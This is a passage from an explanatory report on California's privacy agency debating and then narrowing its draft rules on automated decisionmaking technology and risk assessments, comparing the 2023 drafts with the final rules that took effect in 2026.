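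The biggest cuts came in spring 2025, after Le had left the board. The board adopted the reduced rules on 24 July, and the Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT duties, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

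| | November 2023 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Technology that makes or carries out a decision, or helps a person make one | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Significant decisions | Covered | Covered, but without insurance, criminal justice or essential goods and services |
| Profiling workers and students | Covered | No longer a separate threshold |
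| Profiling in public places | Covered | No longer a threshold |
| Behavioural advertising, under-16s, training | Options for the board | No longer thresholds |
| Pre-use notice, opt-out and access | Required for every listed use, with exceptions | Required for significant decisions, with different exceptions |

The definition changed more than the table shows. Under the final rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

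The CPPA also removed references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would now call their systems AI and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed in its written responses, because the definition covers any technology that performs the functions described, whatever a company calls it.

Under the final rules, the retailer owes the job applicant no pre-use notice, opt-out or explanation if the recruiter understands her enthusiasm score, weighs it with everything else and can overrule it, because the retailer is then not using ADMT. If the software rejects her without that kind of review, she is entitled to the notice and can ask for an explanation. But the retailer can refuse her request to opt out if it lets her appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. It can also refuse if it uses the software solely to assess her ability to do the job, and the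 software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Emotion recognition might not easily meet that last condition. The agency was evidently still thinking about the technology in May 2025, when it added a study by Karen Boyd and Nazanin Andalibi of automated emotion recognition in the workplace to the materials supporting the rules (CPPA, *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text*, 2025).

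## The draft duty to assess risks and Le's defence of it

On 8 December 2023, Le said little about the opt-out right but argued at length for the companion rules on risk assessments, which de la Torre presented to the board. CPPA's *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023) would have required a business to complete an assessment before any risky use of personal information, and would have prohibited that use if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits.

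### What triggered an assessment

A business needed an assessment before doing any of the following:

- selling personal information, or sharing it for cross-site advertising;
- processing sensitive information, except for routine employment tasks such as payroll;
- using ADMT for significant decisions, behavioural advertising, or profiling workers, students or people in public places;
- processing the information of anyone it knew to be under 16;
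- training ADMT or artificial intelligence for certain uses, which the draft marked as a point for the board to discuss.

Some of these activities involved no automated decision. In one of the draft's examples, a toy shop asks children to write their names, addresses and birthdays on paper forms so it can mail them coupons. The shop would have needed an assessment because it knew the children were under 16, although a single assessment could cover all its branches.

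The subcommittee had narrowed the item on training, though it still covered much of the AI industry. In September, CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023) covered the training of any ADMT or AI on personal information. The December version covered only systems that might be used for one of the listed ADMT purposes, to identify people from biometric data, to detect faces, speech or emotions, to make deepfakes, or to run generative models such as large language models.

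Worthe asked whether such a specific list would make sense in five or ten years. De la Torre replied that the agency could amend it in a year or two, and that the Office of Administrative Law might reject vaguer wording.

### What a business had to weigh

Another of the draft's examples was a delivery company that wants to put cameras in its vans to watch its drivers. The company would have had to explain what it would record, why it needed the recordings, how long it would keep them and roughly how many people they would cover. It would also have had to state the benefits specifically.

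The company next had to estimate how serious and how likely each possible harm was, and explain how it had reached those estimates. The draft listed nine kinds of harm to consider where they applied, including discrimination, lost income, damage to reputation, emotional distress and interference with the right to unionise. It also listed coercion, giving the example of an employer that threatens to dismiss anyone who refuses continuous video recording. The company then had to describe its safeguards, say what risk remained, and decide whether that risk outweighed the benefits.

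Because the cameras would profile workers, section 7153 required more. The company had to explain how it evaluated the system for three qualities:

- validity, meaning that the system does what the company intends, and does it accurately;
- reliability, meaning that it does so repeatedly under the expected conditions;
- fairness, which the draft defined as "equality, equity, and avoidance of discrimination harms".

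Under the draft, a business could choose its own measures but would have to justify them and report the results. It would also have to say who would oversee the system and whether that person understood it and could overrule it.

The draft gave no method for comparing unlike things, such as a company's profit and a driver's anxiety. Each company made the comparison itself, although the agency could demand the full assessment within five business days.

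Business groups objected to the role the drafts gave company directors. The Bay Area Council's speaker said directors would have to approve or certify the assessments. The draft only required the business to record when it presented or summarised the assessment to its board, and the senior executive responsible for assessments to certify compliance.

### Power, profit and the number of firms

Le based his case on the power that companies gain by holding large amounts of data about people. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, he described a "huge information and power asymmetry" that could lead to discrimination and other harms. He said the aim of the rules was to make businesses use that power responsibly. He put the number of businesses at around 30,000 at most.

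That figure did not fit his argument. Laird had given a range of 20,000 to 30,000 earlier that morning, when the board was discussing cybersecurity audits. The range counted businesses with revenue of at least $25 million that were based in California or had premises there. The economists had a separate estimate of how many firms handled enough personal information to be covered, but they did not yet have a reliable way to combine the two. Laird called the numbers very preliminary and asked the board not to hold him to them.

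The audit rules had their own size thresholds, but de la Torre pointed out that the risk assessment rules had none. They would therefore apply to any business under the CCPA that did something on the list. That could include a company with revenue below $25 million that handled data on 100,000 residents, or a company in Texas with Californian customers. But some of the firms in Laird's range might do nothing on the list. The true number could therefore have been higher or lower than 30,000.

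De la Torre was worried about smaller firms, some of which would not have a general counsel. She had carried out and reviewed similar assessments, and said they could run to 40 or 80 pages. Le answered that the rules already had several layers of thresholds. He was right that most corner shops would be exempt, but the draft offered no lighter version for a small firm that only just came under the CCPA.

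If the benefit of selling or sharing data was profit, the draft required the business to say so and, where it could, to estimate the amount. Mactaggart thought this strayed from the subject of risk. Shaikh replied that the statute requires businesses to weigh benefits against risks. Le agreed, saying that a business that did not know the benefit could not judge whether the risks outweighed it. Mactaggart later told Le the point was "well said".

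### Whether the software works

Le insisted most strongly that a business making critical decisions about people must know whether its system is valid, reliable and fair. He said the draft's tests were a "tiny subset" of what the federal standards institute NIST recommended for anyone using such systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists validity, reliability and fairness among the features of trustworthy AI. But the framework is voluntary, so it supports Le's view of good practice without showing that the law should require it.

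Mactaggart objected on behalf of companies that simply buy software. He imagined a firm whose accounting program reminds it to pay bills. He said that under the draft's broad definition of ADMT, the firm would have to report whether the program was fair and why it had not bought a different one.

This example was weak because software that reminds a firm to pay a supplier would not normally profile anyone or make a significant decision about them, so the draft would not have required section 7153's tests. Even where those tests applied, a business would have had to explain its choice between systems only if it had evaluated more than one. Shaikh added that developers and service providers would have to give buyers the facts they needed for their assessments.

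Mactaggart had a better answer when Le spoke of access to healthcare and jobs. He said that rules covering only decisions like those "would be a different" matter, but that the draft also covered profiling in public places. Le's argument justified testing systems that make critical decisions, but it gave much less support to the draft's requirement to test every system that profiles shoppers to choose their advertisements.

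Le cited a case in which, he said, a "Medicaid algorithm" had allegedly denied claims wrongly 90% of the time. He almost certainly meant *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action filed in November 2023. The suit concerned Medicare Advantage, which provides private health plans mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicaid is a separate programme for people on low incomes.

The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth had used a program called nH Predict to stop paying early for care after a hospital stay. Their 90% figure was the share of denials reversed on appeal, and they said only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases may well be more likely to appeal, so the figure does not measure how often the program was wrong overall. UnitedHealth denied using the program to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but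 let those based on the insurance contract continue.

The case showed why an insurer should check its software, but it was a poor example for this draft. The rules would probably not have covered nH Predict because of the CCPA's exemptions for medical data.

Le also defended the questions about alternative systems. American discrimination law can prohibit a practice that formally treats everyone alike but harms a protected group more than others. One test is whether the business could have met its needs in a less discriminatory way, and Le said that comparing systems would help to answer this. But the draft did not require businesses to look for alternatives, so a business that had considered only one product could simply say so. Le accepted that the comparison might be "administratively burdensome" and was willing to consider other proposals, but he insisted that businesses making critical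 decisions must at least assess whether their systems work.

### The compelled-speech objection

Mactaggart was most worried about the list of harms. In September 2023 a federal judge had blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. The judge found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak. Mactaggart read out a passage saying that a business has to express ideas to assess how its model might cause harm. He thought the draft had the same flaw because businesses would have to give their views on discrimination, political participation and religious activity.

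De la Torre had backed his similar objection to the cybersecurity rules but did not go as far on risk assessments, because she thought privacy professionals knew how to identify such harms. This answered the practical difficulty, but neither she nor Le answered the constitutional one. Laird said staff were studying the decision.

Later rulings in the children's code case partly favoured Mactaggart's position. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the region upheld the block on the code's risk assessments but sent most of the rest of the law back to the trial judge. The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and the state appealed.

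The appeals court objected to making companies judge whether children might see harmful material, because it thought this would turn the companies into censors for the state. The agency's draft was mainly about how companies handled data, so requiring them to report facts, such as how long they keep a recording, was fairly safe from that objection. Requiring their opinion on whether an advertisement causes "feelings of violation" was more exposed. Removing the list would not have solved the problem entirely, because Mactaggart's own ballot measure required businesses to weigh risks against benefits.

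### The comparison with Europe

Mactaggart asked why California could not accept the assessments that companies already carried out under the GDPR. The draft let a business reuse an assessment written for another law if it met all of California's requirements, or if the business added whatever was missing. Mactaggart wanted the agency to list what a company already complying with the GDPR would need to add.

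Le said a company that had finished a European assessment would be "very close" to finishing a Californian one. He thought the European system was weak in that the public saw few of the results. He said California would do better because more would be made public, at least in abridged form.

Under the draft, businesses would have sent the abridged assessments to the agency but would not have had to publish them. They could also have chosen to include a link to a public copy of the full assessment. The draft would have delivered the benefit Le described only if it had made publication compulsory, as Consumer Reports wanted.

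Ashkan Soltani, the agency's executive director, gave a different reason for going beyond the European model. A foreign regulator had told the agency that most assessments it received lacked the information it needed, so it almost always had to ask for more. De la Torre said instead that the original document could be more flexible if the agency could always ask follow-up questions.

### The argument over deadlines

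The draft gave businesses 24 months to assess risky processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. Le suggested 12 months, because companies had plenty of advance notice. De la Torre replied that companies could not sensibly start before the rules were final, since they might do unnecessary work or leave something out. She also pointed out that other states' privacy laws did not cover employees, so even experienced compliance teams would have new work.

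The discussion then moved to the separate 24-month deadline for the first submission to the agency. Urban was content with 12 months. Le asked Mactaggart and Worthe for their views. Both preferred 24 months, as did de la Torre. Urban took this as a consensus for 24 months, and Le did not press the point.

Le had more success with later submissions, which staff had proposed requiring every year. De la Torre wanted less paperwork because she thought the value lay in doing the assessment, not in sending it. Le suggested that businesses might submit only when an assessment had changed, though he was also content with the draft. Mactaggart and Worthe supported his suggestion. Members also favoured a review every three years, with an earlier update if a change in the processing increased the risks or reduced the benefits.

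### What the final rules kept

The CPPA's March 2024 draft limited the triggers for profiling at work, in education and in public places to "systematic observation", which it defined as methodical and regular or continuous. Mactaggart had proposed this in December, borrowing it from the GDPR, and Le had been open to it.

The final rules kept the duty to assess risks. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) lists sections 7150 to 7157, which contain the duty, among those adopted. Selling or sharing data, processing sensitive information and using ADMT for significant decisions all still require an assessment. So does using software to draw conclusions about workers or students from systematic observation, although such monitoring no longer gives them a separate right to opt out. Training a system to make significant decisions or recognise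 faces also still requires an assessment, but training a generative model no longer does in itself. The final text no longer mentions artificial intelligence but still affects it through risk assessments, according to Goodwin's *California's New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), a law-firm commentary.

The duties began on 1 January 2026 and the first submissions are due on 1 April 2028, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025). Businesses therefore have 27 months before they must submit anything, compared with the 12 that Le had suggested. The CPPA announced that they must then give the agency a summary of their risk assessment information and attest that they completed the required assessments. The rules do not require them to publish the summary or the attestation.

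The 2023 draft banned processing whose risks outweighed its benefits, but the final rules dropped that ban. Like the statute, the final section 7154 describes restricting or prohibiting such processing as the goal of an assessment. The section does not expressly order a business to stop.
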